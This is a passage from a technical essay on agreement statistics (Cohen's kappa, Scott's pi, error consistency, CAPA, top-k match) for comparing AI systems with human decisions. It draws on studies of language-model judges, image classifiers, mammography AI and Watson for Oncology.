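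Thakur and colleagues tested 13 automatic judges, 11 of them language models, on the easy task of deciding whether other models' answers to 400 trivia questions matched a reference answer. Individual people agreed with the human majority 98.5% of the time, with a pi of 96 on a scale of 100. Most judges also had high raw agreement, but only GPT-4 Turbo and two large Llama models reached a pi in the high 80s. Judges with more than 90% raw agreement could still give a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one. When pi was above 80, the difference was at most about 5 points.

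Thakur and colleagues conclude that pi distinguishes judges better than raw agreement. Part of that is only a change of scale, since if two judges face the same chance agreement of 60%, every point of raw agreement becomes 2.5 points after the correction, and so does every point of sampling error. The more convincing evidence is that the order sometimes changed. The small model Gemma 2B had higher raw agreement than a program that looked for an exact match with the reference answer, but it had the lowest pi of all. (One appendix gives Cohen's formula under the name of Scott's pi, so some of the published values may really be kappas.)

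The study also supports the common reading of a chance-corrected score as roughly the share of cases a judge gets right without guessing, provided the task has clear answers. Thakur and colleagues fitted a model in which a judge gives the right verdict on a certain share of answers and guesses on the rest. For the eight judges they list, the fitted share was within four points of pi. This reading fails when people disagree, as the majority follower's score of 0.525 shows.

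A high pi was not necessary for choosing the best model. A program that checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response had a pi of only 64, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did (a rank correlation of 0.99). Its mistakes were consistent enough not to affect the order much.

Phi, another popular coefficient, is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no answers. Rao and Callison-Burch show that for such answers the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations and the Matthews coefficient all equal phi, as long as both raters use both answers, so reporting several of them adds no evidence. Kappa has the same numerator as phi, up to a factor of two, but a different denominator. The two are equal if the system and the person admit at the same rate, and otherwise kappa is closer to zero. For the majority follower, which admits 30% of patients while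 people admit 25%, phi is 0.529 and kappa is 0.525. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting kappa alongside raw agreement because the gap between kappa and phi shows how far the overall rates differ, though an evaluator could also just report the two rates.

### What a system learns from kappa

A system that maximizes agreement with a random person gives the most popular answer in every case, so when the choice is whether to admit, it admits if more than half of people would. Maximizing kappa instead moves that threshold. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) shows more generally that the best boundary between classes depends on the measure, using two simulated sets of 100 points on which the error rate, the F-measure and the Matthews coefficient each have a different best boundary. The paper gives no formula for the boundary that maximizes kappa, but a short derivation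 produces one.

Let r be the share of all decisions in which people admit, s the share in which the system admits, and K the highest kappa that any policy can reach on these cases. Every policy then satisfies (A − E) / (1 − E) ≤ K, which rearranges to

A − (1 − K)E ≤ K

with equality only for the best policies. To maximize kappa, a system must therefore maximize A − (1 − K)E, and it can do this one case at a time.

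Take a case in which a share p of people would admit, and switch the system's answer from "send home" to "admit". The system gains agreement with the share p and loses it with the share 1 − p, so its agreement on that case changes by 2p − 1. The switch also affects chance agreement, which is E = sr + (1 − s)(1 − r). Each extra admission changes it by r − (1 − r), a drop of 1 − 2r. The switch raises the total if

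2p − 1 + (1 − K)(1 − 2r) > 0

or, after rearranging, if

p > r + K(1 − 2r)/2

This threshold lies between the overall human rate r and one half, so the system favours whichever answer people give less often. If people admit 5% of the time and the best attainable kappa is 0.6, the threshold is 32%, and the system admits some patients whom most people would send home. When "admit" is the more common answer, the threshold is above one half, and the system favours sending patients home. Apart from exact ties, answering at random never improves kappa, so kappa gives no reason to imitate the human-like sampler.

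At the original desk, the threshold is 0.25 + 0.525 × 0.5/2 = 38%. No group of patients falls between 38% and 50%, so the majority follower is also the best policy for kappa. The two come apart in a variant with 60 cases that 5% of people would admit, 10 that 45% would, and 30 that 60% would. The overall human rate is now 25.5%, and the threshold is about 39%. A system that maximizes kappa therefore admits the middle ten as well:

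| | Majority follower | Also admits the middle ten |
|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted (people would admit 25.5) | 30 | 40 |
| Majority accuracy | 100% | 90% |
| Agreement with a random person | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.515 | 0.545 |
| Scott's pi | 0.514 | 0.535 |
| Phi | 0.518 | 0.576 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.674 | 0.634 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.61 | 0.59 |

With no new information about the patients, the system has changed ten decisions to go against the majority view, and it now admits far more patients than people would. Kappa still rises by three points, because raw agreement falls by one point while chance agreement falls by almost five. Scott's pi also rises, although it was supposed to penalize a difference in rates, and phi rises the most. Only the two coefficients that do not penalize constant answers fall.

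Admitting the middle ten may still be the better policy. If missing a seriously ill patient is much worse than filling a bed unnecessarily, a hospital might well want to admit whenever 39% of physicians would. But the formula for the threshold uses only the human admission rate and the best attainable kappa. A hospital that wants a lower threshold should instead base it on how bad each mistake is.

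### Kappa and language models as judges

Many published kappas now come from language models that judge other models' answers. Norman and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest evaluation of such judges so far, covering 21 models from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons introduced by Zheng and colleagues, the judges' exact match with people was between 79% and 85%, but their kappas were only between 0.376 and 0.511. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, with an exact match of 84.9%. The gap between the two figures, which the researchers call "kappa deflation", ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 points.

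Chance explains only part of that gap. From the definition of kappa,

A − kappa = (1 − A) × E / (1 − E)

With two equally common answers, E is 50% and the gap equals the rate of disagreement, 1 − A. This roughly holds for the other two benchmarks in the study. On RewardBench, the judges disagreed with the correct label in about 9% of cases on average, and the average gap was about 10 points. On JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 comparisons with objectively correct answers, the figures were 21% and about 24 points. On MT-Bench, the judges disagreed in only 17% of cases, but the average gap was 38.6 points, more than twice the 17 points expected with two equally common answers.

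Ties probably account for most of the rest. Norman and colleagues exclude comparisons that people called a tie when they calculate exact match, but they appear to include them in kappa. If so, the two figures describe different sets of cases. In Zheng and colleagues' study, including ties lowered GPT-4's agreement with people from 85% to 66%. If chance agreement among three options is a third, as they assume, 66% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49. Of the total drop from 0.85 to 0.49, 19 points would then come from including ties and 17 from correcting for chance.

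Judges may do badly on ties because they rarely declare them. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared GPT-4.1 with human voters on a different collection of chatbot comparisons. The model called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons a tie, far fewer than people did, so when a person declares a tie, it will almost certainly count as a disagreement.

Norman and colleagues instead attribute the large gap to the balance between MT-Bench's three labels, which they say raises chance agreement. The arithmetic doesn't support this, because balanced labels give the lowest possible chance agreement when two raters have the same label rates. With three balanced labels, 85% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.78. Their advice to report kappa next to exact match is still sound, provided that both figures cover the same cases.

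The study also shows that a judge's kappa on one benchmark does little to predict its kappa on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but only the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench. All the judges were within 13.5 points of each other on MT-Bench but were spread across 60 points on JudgeBench. A corrected score near 1 can also mislead if it measures the wrong kind of agreement, since a judge that repeats the same biased choice agrees with itself. Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself almost perfectly when it judged the same comparisons again (an alpha of 0.992), but it had the strongest bias of all the judges towards answers in a particular position.

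### Abstentions and pooled questions

Some judges may also answer "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on language-model judges and found that researchers rarely say how they treated such answers, or ties and invalid outputs. There are three common methods, and each one answers a different question:

- Leaving out every case on which either side abstained measures agreement where both were willing to commit.
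- Counting an abstention as a "no" measures agreement on who gets a "yes".
- Keeping it as a third answer also measures whether the system abstains on the same cases as people.

Rao and Callison-Burch apply the three methods to the same judgments in an invented table of 100 cases. Kappa is about 0.42 with the first method, 0.39 with the second and 0.37 with the third, while raw agreement ranges from 71% down to 60%.

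The first method is also easy to exploit. Suppose the majority follower abstains on the ten middle patients in the variant of the desk that includes them. Its kappa on the remaining 90 cases is 0.59, higher than any policy can reach on all 100, although its decisions on those 90 haven't changed. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend reporting coverage, the share of cases on which the system committed to an answer. Findeis and colleagues apply a similar discount by multiplying kappa by the share of comparisons without ties. The abstaining desk would then score 0.59 × 0.9, or about 0.535. It scores 0.515 when it decides every case, so the discount reduces the incentive to avoid hard cases but doesn't remove it.

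Abstaining can raise agreement but lower kappa. If the system at the original desk abstained on all 30 contested patients and sent the other 70 home, its agreement would rise from 81% to 90%. Its kappa would fall to zero, because it would give the same answer in every case it decided.

Kappa's protection against constant answers can also fail when evaluators pool different questions. Judges often grade a response against a list of criteria, and Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with two. People mark the first as met for 80% of responses and the second for 5%. A judge with a kappa of 0.9 on the first and 0.2 on the second averages 0.55, but pooling all the decisions into one table gives a kappa close to 0.9.

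Pooling the same two criteria can even give a high kappa to a judge that reads nothing, always answering "met" for the first criterion and "not met" for the second. Its kappa on each criterion is zero. If there are equally many decisions on both, it agrees with people on 87.5% of the pooled decisions, and chance agreement is 50%, so its pooled kappa is 0.75. The judge gets credit for knowing which question it is answering. A hospital that pooled decisions about chest pain and sprained ankles could give the same kind of credit to a system that admitted everyone with chest pain and no one with a sprained ankle. Calculating kappa separately for each question avoids this, but the results for rare questions are noisier.

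### Reporting the two kinds of agreement separately

Raw agreement, kappa and phi all stay the same if the number of patients only the system admits is swapped with the number only the person admits, so none of them can show whether a system admits too many patients or too few. *Death to kappa* (Pontius and Millones, 2011), which Thakur and colleagues cite among kappa's critics, splits disagreement into a part that comes from different totals and a part that comes from choosing different cases. The majority follower at the original desk disagrees with a random person in 19 of 100 cases. Five of these come from its five extra admissions, and 14 come from admitting different patients. The split shows the size of the difference in totals but not its direction, which requires the admission rates.

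Medical regulation offers a simple alternative. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, published draft statistical guidance in March 2003 and a final version in March 2007 for diagnostic tests that return either a positive or a negative result. The guidance distinguishes between two kinds of benchmark, and the kind a manufacturer uses determines which measures it may put on the label. One kind is a reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. A manufacturer that compares its test with a reference standard can report sensitivity (the share of people with the condition who test positive) and specificity (the share without it who test negative).

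The second kind is any other method, such as an older test that may itself be wrong. The calculation stays the same, but the results have different names. Positive percent agreement is the share of the older test's positives that the new test calls positive, and negative percent agreement is the corresponding share of its negatives. The names make clear that the figures measure agreement, not whether either test is correct. A comparison with physicians' decisions is of this second kind unless someone has established which patients needed a bed.

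At the original desk, the constant policy has a positive agreement of 0% and a negative agreement of 100%, which makes it easy to spot. The majority follower has 72% and 84%. In the variant, the system that maximizes kappa admits the middle ten, which raises positive agreement from 71% to 88% and lowers negative agreement from 84% to 77%. A hospital can use these figures to decide whether it wants that tradeoff, which it couldn't see from the rise in kappa from 0.515 to 0.545 alone.

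Averaging the two percentages into one score, often called balanced accuracy, brings the problem back in a stronger form. A system scores higher by admitting whenever the share of people who would admit in a given case is above people's overall admission rate. In the variant that rate is 25.5%, which is even lower than kappa's threshold of 39%.

The pair of percentages also has a limitation, because it depends on which side is the benchmark. The majority follower admits 72% of the patients whom a random person would admit, but a random person would admit only 60% of the patients whom the majority follower admits. Researchers therefore need to state whose decisions are in the denominator, or print the whole two-by-two table so that readers can calculate either figure and kappa.

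## Do the system and people make the same mistakes?

For some decisions, the right answer eventually becomes known, as when a biopsy can show whether a shadow on a scan was cancer. High agreement is then less impressive than it looks, because two accurate deciders agree whenever both are right. If each answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they agree 90.5% of the time.

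Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which shows whether two deciders tend to fail on the same cases. It applies kappa to whether each answer was right, and ignores what the answer was:

1. Mark every answer from both deciders as right or wrong.
2. Find the observed agreement, which is the share of cases where both are right or both are wrong.
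3. Calculate the agreement expected from the two accuracies, a and b, if errors were independent: ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).
4. Apply kappa's formula to the observed and expected agreement.

Suppose a hospital later establishes which of 100 patients needed a bed, and a physician turns out to have been right about 80 of them. Three systems were also right about 80. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% for each of them, but their errors fall on different patients:

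| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 74 | 64 | 60 |
| Only the physician wrong | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| Only the system wrong | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 88% | 68% | 60% |
| Error consistency | 0.63 | 0 | −0.25 |

System 1 mostly repeats the physician's mistakes, System 2 errs independently, and System 3 errs only where the physician is right.

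System 2 would still score above zero on ordinary kappa. If 25 patients needed a bed, and the physician and the system each missed ten of them and admitted ten others unnecessarily, kappa would be 0.15. Their answers are related because both use real information about who needs a bed, even though their errors are unrelated.

### How high can the score go?

Geirhos and colleagues tested the measure on 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Ten people and a range of image-recognition networks chose among 16 categories, and the correct answer was the shape. Error consistency averaged 0.331 between pairs of people, but was only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, did no better (0.066). Error consistency between the two networks was 0.711. Geirhos and colleagues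 concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies.

The gap between 0.331 and 0.068 exaggerates the evidence for this. Two deciders with accuracies a and b can agree on at most 1 − |a − b| of the cases, because the more accurate one must be right on some cases that the other gets wrong. People named the shape about 78% of the time and ResNet-50 only 18%, which limits their error consistency to about 0.12. ResNet-50's score was therefore more than half of the maximum. The difference in accuracy is good evidence that people and the network see these images differently, but error consistency adds little to it. The similarity between the two networks is more informative, since both were right 18% of the time and their score could have been anything up to 1.

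Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that this limit favours pairs of people, whose accuracies are usually close. It also penalizes systems that are better than people. A perfect system scores zero with everyone, and a system that is right about 95 of the 100 patients can have an error consistency of at most 0.35 with the physician, even if the physician was also wrong about the other five.

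Klein and colleagues prove that when two deciders are equally accurate, the score equals the share of results one would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent, to produce the same overlap. System 1 behaves as if it had copied the physician on about 63% of patients.

The score is also noisy. In simulations with 400 cases, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines in an influential earlier benchmark. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 cases per decider and an accuracy of around 75%, and certainly no more than 90%, because errors become too rare at higher accuracy. When they reanalysed the benchmark's 52 models, people were still more consistent with each other than with the models. But every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours', so much of the ranking could be due to chance.

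### Do newer models fail where people fail?

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 models with ten people on 80 black silhouettes of objects. They also rewrite error consistency in a form that makes its meaning clearer. For each image, let x be 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let y be the share of people who are right. The model then agrees with people on that image at the rate xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). Averaging this over the images and subtracting the expected agreement, E, leaves twice the covariance of x and y, so

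error consistency = 2 × Cov(x, y) / (1 − E)

The covariance is positive if the model tends to succeed on the images that people find easy, and zero if its successes are unrelated to how easy people find the images.

People named 72% of the silhouettes correctly, and pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.489. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of those matched or exceeded 0.489. The table shows three of the four, with two other models for comparison:

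| Model | Accuracy | Gave the most common human answer | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 81% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 80% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 80% | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 71% | 0.389 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 71% | 0.319 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most common human answer more often than the correct one, so it must have repeated some of people's mistakes. The accuracy limit doesn't explain the difference between it and Claude Sonnet 5, since their accuracies would allow scores of up to about 0.85 for Opus 4.6 and 0.70 for Sonnet 5.

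Eighty images are far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend, and the highest of 45 noisy scores is probably inflated by chance. Athreya and Malladi claim only that Claude Opus 4.6 is on a par with people. When each person was scored against the other nine, the scores ranged from 0.313 to 0.616, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 fall within that range.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with harder images. They distorted photographs in six artificial ways, such as covering them with stickers or rebuilding them as mosaics of other pictures, then collected 11,400 answers from 19 people and tested 58 models. The best model was right 67.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47% for the average person. Yet error consistency with people stayed low, ranging from 0 to 0.4 according to the main text and from 0.15 to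 0.45 according to a figure caption. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have become better than people without becoming more like them.

That may be true, but each image had only one human answer, so the experiment can't show how consistent people would be with each other. The top of either range is above the 0.331 that pairs of people reached on the shape and texture images. The accuracy gap also means the best model can score at most about 0.60 with the average person.

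Differences in difficulty can instead raise the score. Suppose two deciders are each right on 95% of easy images and 25% of hard ones, with independent errors within each group. If half the images are easy, their error consistency over the whole set is 0.51, although all they share is that both find the hard images hard. A high score therefore doesn't prove that two deciders work alike, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. The LAION-C images range from nearly intact to almost unrecognizable, which should raise the scores, so the low scores are better evidence of a real difference.

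Outside image recognition, the results depend on the task. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people solved 82.5% of the problems that the language model DeepSeek-R1 got right but 47.8% of those it got wrong. Given overall human accuracy of 78.8%, the covariance formula gives an error consistency of about 0.24. But *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that people did worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions and best on questions about images, while 18 models showed the reverse order.

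### Which wrong answer, and how confidently?

With more than two options, a system and a person can both be wrong but give different answers. Error consistency counts this as agreement. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) therefore proposes a separate measure, which calculates kappa on the answers themselves, using only the cases that both got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, instead build the choice of answer into a single score called CAPA, which also uses the probabilities that language models assign to each option. If two models give option k the probabilities q₁(k) and q₂(k), the observed agreement is the average of Σ q₁(k)q₂(k) over all questions. This is the same sum as for agreement with a random person, with a second model in place of the people. The expected agreement is

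E = c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) / (K − 1)

where c₁ and c₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and K is the number of options. (If K varies, the formula uses the average of 1 / (K − 1).) The second term assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. In practice, some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimated from other models' answers how often wrong answers coincide on each question. CAPA gave higher values than a score based on those estimates, but ranked pairs of models almost identically.

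Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions that have two options each. The first model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the second model gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct only on the first question, so both models get the first question right and the second wrong, and their error consistency is the maximum of 1. For CAPA, the observed agreement is 0.61 and the expected agreement is 0.505, which gives a score of 0.21.

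The lower score partly reflects the difference in confidence, but most of the drop occurs because CAPA treats each model as if it drew its answers at random from its probabilities. Unless the models are certain, even identical probabilities produce disagreements, and comparing the first model with itself gives a CAPA of only 0.49. A low CAPA can therefore mean that two models are unsure, even if they are unsure in exactly the same way.

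Goel and colleagues also had to choose between Cohen's and Scott's definitions of chance agreement. Scott's definition uses the average of the two models' accuracies for both models. On questions with two options, a pair with accuracies of 20% and 80% would then have an expected agreement of 50%, the same as a pair that are both right half the time. Cohen's definition keeps the accuracies separate and gives 32% for the unequal pair. If that pair agrees on 40% of questions, the most its accuracies allow, the weaker model is right only where the stronger one is too. Cohen's definition then gives a score of 0.12, while Scott's gives −0.20 because it also penalizes the difference in accuracy. Thakur and colleagues wanted such differences to count when they compared automatic judges with people, and Goel and colleagues accept Scott's definition for that purpose. But a measure of shared mistakes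 should take the accuracies as given, so Cohen's definition suits it better.

Shared mistakes also matter when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge the answers of other models without a reference answer. All nine gave higher scores to models with which they had a higher CAPA, even after adjustment for accuracy. A judge probably accepts a wrong answer more readily if it would have made the same mistake.

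### What will both of them miss?

Error consistency is useful in practice because it shows whether people and a decision system will miss the same cases. Suppose the hospital reviews every patient on whom the physician and the system disagree, and the review always finds the right answer. The only remaining mistakes are those where both were wrong: 14 patients with System 1, four with System 2 and none with System 3. All three systems are equally accurate, but System 3 is the most useful as a check because it agrees least with the physician. A developer who selected systems for high agreement would pick System 1.

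Mammography provides a real example. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* examined 454 cancers in South Korean women who had already had cancer in the other breast. An AI system detected 60% of them on mammograms and radiologists detected 54%:

| | Radiologists detected | Radiologists missed |
|---|---|---|
| AI detected | 205 | 66 |
| AI missed | 38 | 145 |

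The error consistency is about 0.54. Both missed the same 145 cancers, and together they found 68%. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 85 of the same cancers and together found 81%. Some of the 145 may not have been visible on a mammogram. A second reader of the same images wouldn't find those, but another kind of scan might. Ultrasound, MRI and other methods found the cancers that radiologists had missed.

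These figures cover only women with cancer, so they don't measure false alarms. A hospital would also want error consistency calculated separately for women without cancer. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) warns that pooling the two kinds of case mixes two different correlations, in proportions that depend on how common each kind is.

Error consistency also counts every miss the same, however serious it is. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either AI or human readers, but not both, had missed. The cancers AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those people missed.

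## When is a match within the top few options enough?

Some systems give a doctor a short list of options and leave the final decision to the doctor. An evaluator may score such a system by top-k match, which counts a success if the human choice appears anywhere among the k options listed.

Top-k matching makes sense when several options can be acceptable for the same case and a person will choose between them. For example, a physician may list possible illnesses before ordering tests. An unlikely illness on the list usually does little harm, while a missing one may delay treatment. The measure makes much less sense for a system that acts alone. Software that admits patients without asking anyone has to pick one option, so ranking the right one second doesn't help the patient.

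### What a longer list does to the score

For a single case, a list's expected score is the share of people who would pick one of its options. Adding an option can't lower that share. The highest-scoring list of length k contains the k most popular options, in any order.

A list of k options drawn at random from K contains the human choice with probability k/K. At the emergency desk K is 2, so a system that lists both "admit" and "send home" for every patient scores 100% but gives the physician no information about which to choose.

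Suppose the desk instead chooses among five destinations, and that for one patient with chest pain, 40% of physicians would choose a few hours of observation, 30% home, 20% a general ward, 8% the cardiac unit and 2% intensive care. The last column below applies kappa's formula, using the random list's score as the chance agreement.

| Options listed | Most popular options | Random list | Corrected for chance |
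|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 70% | 40% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 90% | 60% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 98% | 80% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | undefined |

Even the corrected score rises with each option added to the list, unless the options left off are all equally popular, in which case it stays the same. This is because one minus the corrected score equals K times the average share of the options left off, and moving the most popular of them onto the list lowers that average. Correcting for a random list therefore doesn't make scores for lists of different lengths comparable.

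A looser definition of a match can also hide differences between systems. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of software for cancer care, covers two versions of a program called Lung Cancer Assistant. The version based on guideline rules exactly matched the recorded treatment in 57% of cases, and the version based on probabilities did so in 27%. Counting partial matches as well raised the scores to 79% and 76%.

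### Watson for Oncology in Bangalore

IBM's Watson for Oncology labelled cancer treatments "recommended", "for consideration" or "not recommended". Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped to train it. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's output with the decisions of a tumour board, a panel of specialists who discuss each patient's treatment together. The study reported 93% agreement across 638 breast cancers at the Manipal cancer centre in Bangalore. Four of its eleven authors worked for IBM or had retired from it.

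Two choices by the researchers raised this figure. They counted a match if the board's treatment was in either of Watson's first two groups, and they asked the board to reconsider the cases in which there was no match. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, worked back through the paper's results to find out how much each choice contributed:

| What counts as agreement | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The board's original choice was "recommended" | 46% |
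| The board's original choice was "recommended" or "for consideration" | 73% |
| The same, after the board reconsidered the disagreements | 93% |

A news report in The Hospitalist on an earlier presentation of the study supports the middle figure. It gives agreement of 79% for 514 patients whose cancer had not spread and 46% for 124 patients whose cancer had, which works out to 73% overall. (This 46% counts both of Watson's groups, so it measures something different from the 46% in the table.) In that earlier presentation, agreement after reconsideration was 90%.

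The researchers had a good reason for a second review. The board had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, but Watson's recommendations all dated from 2016, when newer drugs and guidelines were available. The board also didn't know what Watson had recommended. But as Coiera points out, the board reconsidered only the disagreements, so agreement could only rise. Some of the original matches might have become mismatches if the board had reviewed those cases again too.

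Suppose the board's second opinion on any case had the same 73% chance of matching Watson as its first, and was independent of that first opinion. Reviewing only the 27% of cases with a disagreement would then raise agreement by chance alone to 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.73, or 92.7%, almost exactly the published figure. A real board would repeat most of its earlier decisions, so chance probably can't account for the whole rise. But we can't tell from the study how much of the rise came from new treatments and how much from the board changing its mind.

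The 27 points between 46% and 73% come from the "for consideration" group. Coiera couldn't tell from the paper how many treatments that group usually contained. If it held two, the extra matches would be fairly impressive, but if it held ten, many would be unsurprising. The number of available treatments also matters, because a list of a given length covers more of the possibilities when there are fewer of them. According to The Hospitalist, agreement was 67.9% for triple-negative cancers, which lack three common drug targets, but 35% for cancers that had spread and lacked just one of those targets, HER2. Somashekhar explained that patients with triple-negative cancers have fewer treatment options.

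Coiera also raises objections that a different formula wouldn't fix. Two oncology fellows read the patients' records and entered the data into Watson, and the researchers didn't check whether both would have entered the same case the same way. The study also left out several rarer types of breast cancer that Watson hadn't been trained on. Researchers still use the basic design, and *High Concordance Between GPT-4o and Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decisions in Breast Cancer* applies it to a language model.

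### What people do with the list

Counting the second group added less agreement in an American study. McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, showed three breast cancer specialists descriptions of 88 patients from a cancer centre in New Jersey. In 223 readings, the specialists chose a "recommended" treatment 78.5% of the time and one "for consideration" 9.4% of the time. Including the second group raised agreement by 9 points, compared with 27 in Bangalore.

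The researchers also asked ten cancer doctors who didn't specialize in breast cancer to choose a treatment, look at Watson's options and choose again. Alongside the options, the doctors saw how similar patients had been treated and how long they had survived.

| Treatment chosen by the non-specialists | Before seeing Watson's options | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 62.5% | 87.9% |
| For consideration | 13.0% | 7.4% |
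| Not recommended | 24.5% | 4.7% |

McNamara and colleagues measured agreement with Watson. They describe this result as an improvement in treatment decisions, but some of the doctors may simply have deferred to Watson. After seeing its options, the non-specialists chose from Watson's first two groups 95.3% of the time. The specialists did so 88.5% of the time, slightly less often than before they saw the options. If the specialists' judgment is the standard, the non-specialists agreed with Watson too often.

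The result also suggests that the order of a list matters. Top-k match gives the same credit for a "recommended" treatment as for one "for consideration", but the doctors shifted their choices towards the recommended treatments and away from those for consideration. An evaluator who checks only whether the right option is on the list will miss the effect of ranking a worse one first.

### Agreement and patients' outcomes

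Watson did much worse in a 2017 pilot at Rigshospitalet, a leading hospital in Copenhagen. Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020), in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*, report that oncologists tested it on 31 virtual patients. Its advice matched Danish practice for about a third of them, was somewhat similar for another third and was completely different for the rest. Agreement was therefore about one third, or two thirds if "somewhat similar" counts. With so few patients, the one-third figure could easily be off by 15 percentage points in either direction.

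The oncologists and IBM's team attributed the mismatch mainly to Watson following American treatment guidelines and giving extra weight to American studies, some of which the Danish doctors considered biased. Other studies also suggest that agreement depends on where the human decisions come from. In New Jersey, the specialist who had once worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering chose Watson's "recommended" treatment 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the other two, though this difference could be due to chance. According to McNamara and colleagues, one Chinese study found that treatment cost was the main reason for disagreement.

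None of this shows whether Watson's advice was better or worse for patients. Tupasela and Di Nucci argue that agreement can't settle that question, because Watson and the doctors may agree on a good choice or a bad one. Agreement on a bad choice falsely reassures the doctors and encourages the developers to keep the mistake. When the two disagree, either may be right. Even agreement on a good choice has limited value, since Watson only confirms what the doctors already knew. Tupasela and Di Nucci recommend following patients for years to see which guidelines lead to better survival and fewer recurrences.

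Their argument is sound, though agreement is somewhat informative if we know something about the quality of the doctors' decisions. Suppose each patient has one best treatment and the board in Bangalore chose it 80% of the time. If Watson's first recommendation matched the board's in 46% of cases, it was the best treatment in at least 26% of cases (if Watson agreed with all of the board's mistakes) and at most 66% (if Watson was right every time the board was wrong). That range is too wide to decide whether to use the system, and nobody knows whether the 80% assumption is accurate.

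### Taking account of order and length

Coiera suggests reporting the median rank at which Watson's list matched the human choice, instead of a plain yes or no. An evaluator would also have to decide how to rank a miss. Leaving misses out would favour a system that listed a single option and was usually wrong.

Another common score is the reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the human choice comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and nothing if it is missing. For the patient with chest pain, listing observation, home and ward in that order has an expected score of 0.40 + 0.30/2 + 0.20/3, or about 0.62. Reversing the list lowers this to 0.48, although the top-3 match is 90% either way. But adding options to the end of a list still can't reduce the score.

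To discourage long lists, an evaluator has to charge for their length. The table compares two ways of doing this, with the options always in order of popularity:

| Options listed | Top-k match | Reciprocal rank | Match divided by length | Match minus 15 points per option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.40 | 40% | 25 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.55 | 35% | 40 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.62 | 30% | 45 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.64 | 24.5% | 38 |
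| 5 | 100% | 0.64 | 20% | 25 |

Dividing the score by the list's length makes a single option the best list whenever one option is more popular than the others, which removes the reason for having a list. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each option is more flexible. With a penalty of 15 points, an option is worth listing only if more than 15% of people would choose it, which here means the first three. The evaluator has to choose the penalty, ideally to reflect the time each extra option takes to consider and the harm it could cause if someone picks it by mistake.

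The simplest remedy is to require every system to list the same number of options, so that none can gain by listing more. This doesn't show whether the extra options are any good, but an evaluator could check that by asking people to mark every option they would accept.

### Comparing a system's list with physicians' lists

Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, combine a fixed list length with a comparison between experts. They collected 360 patient-physician dialogues. In half of them, two medical experts played the parts, and in the other half an actor played the patient and a language model played the physician. Seven resident physicians and the language models under test read every dialogue and gave up to three diagnoses for each.

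The comparison uses two scores. For n dialogues and lists of k diagnoses, they are:

precision = (number of matching pairs of diagnoses) / (n × k²)

recall = (number of dialogues with at least one matching pair) / n

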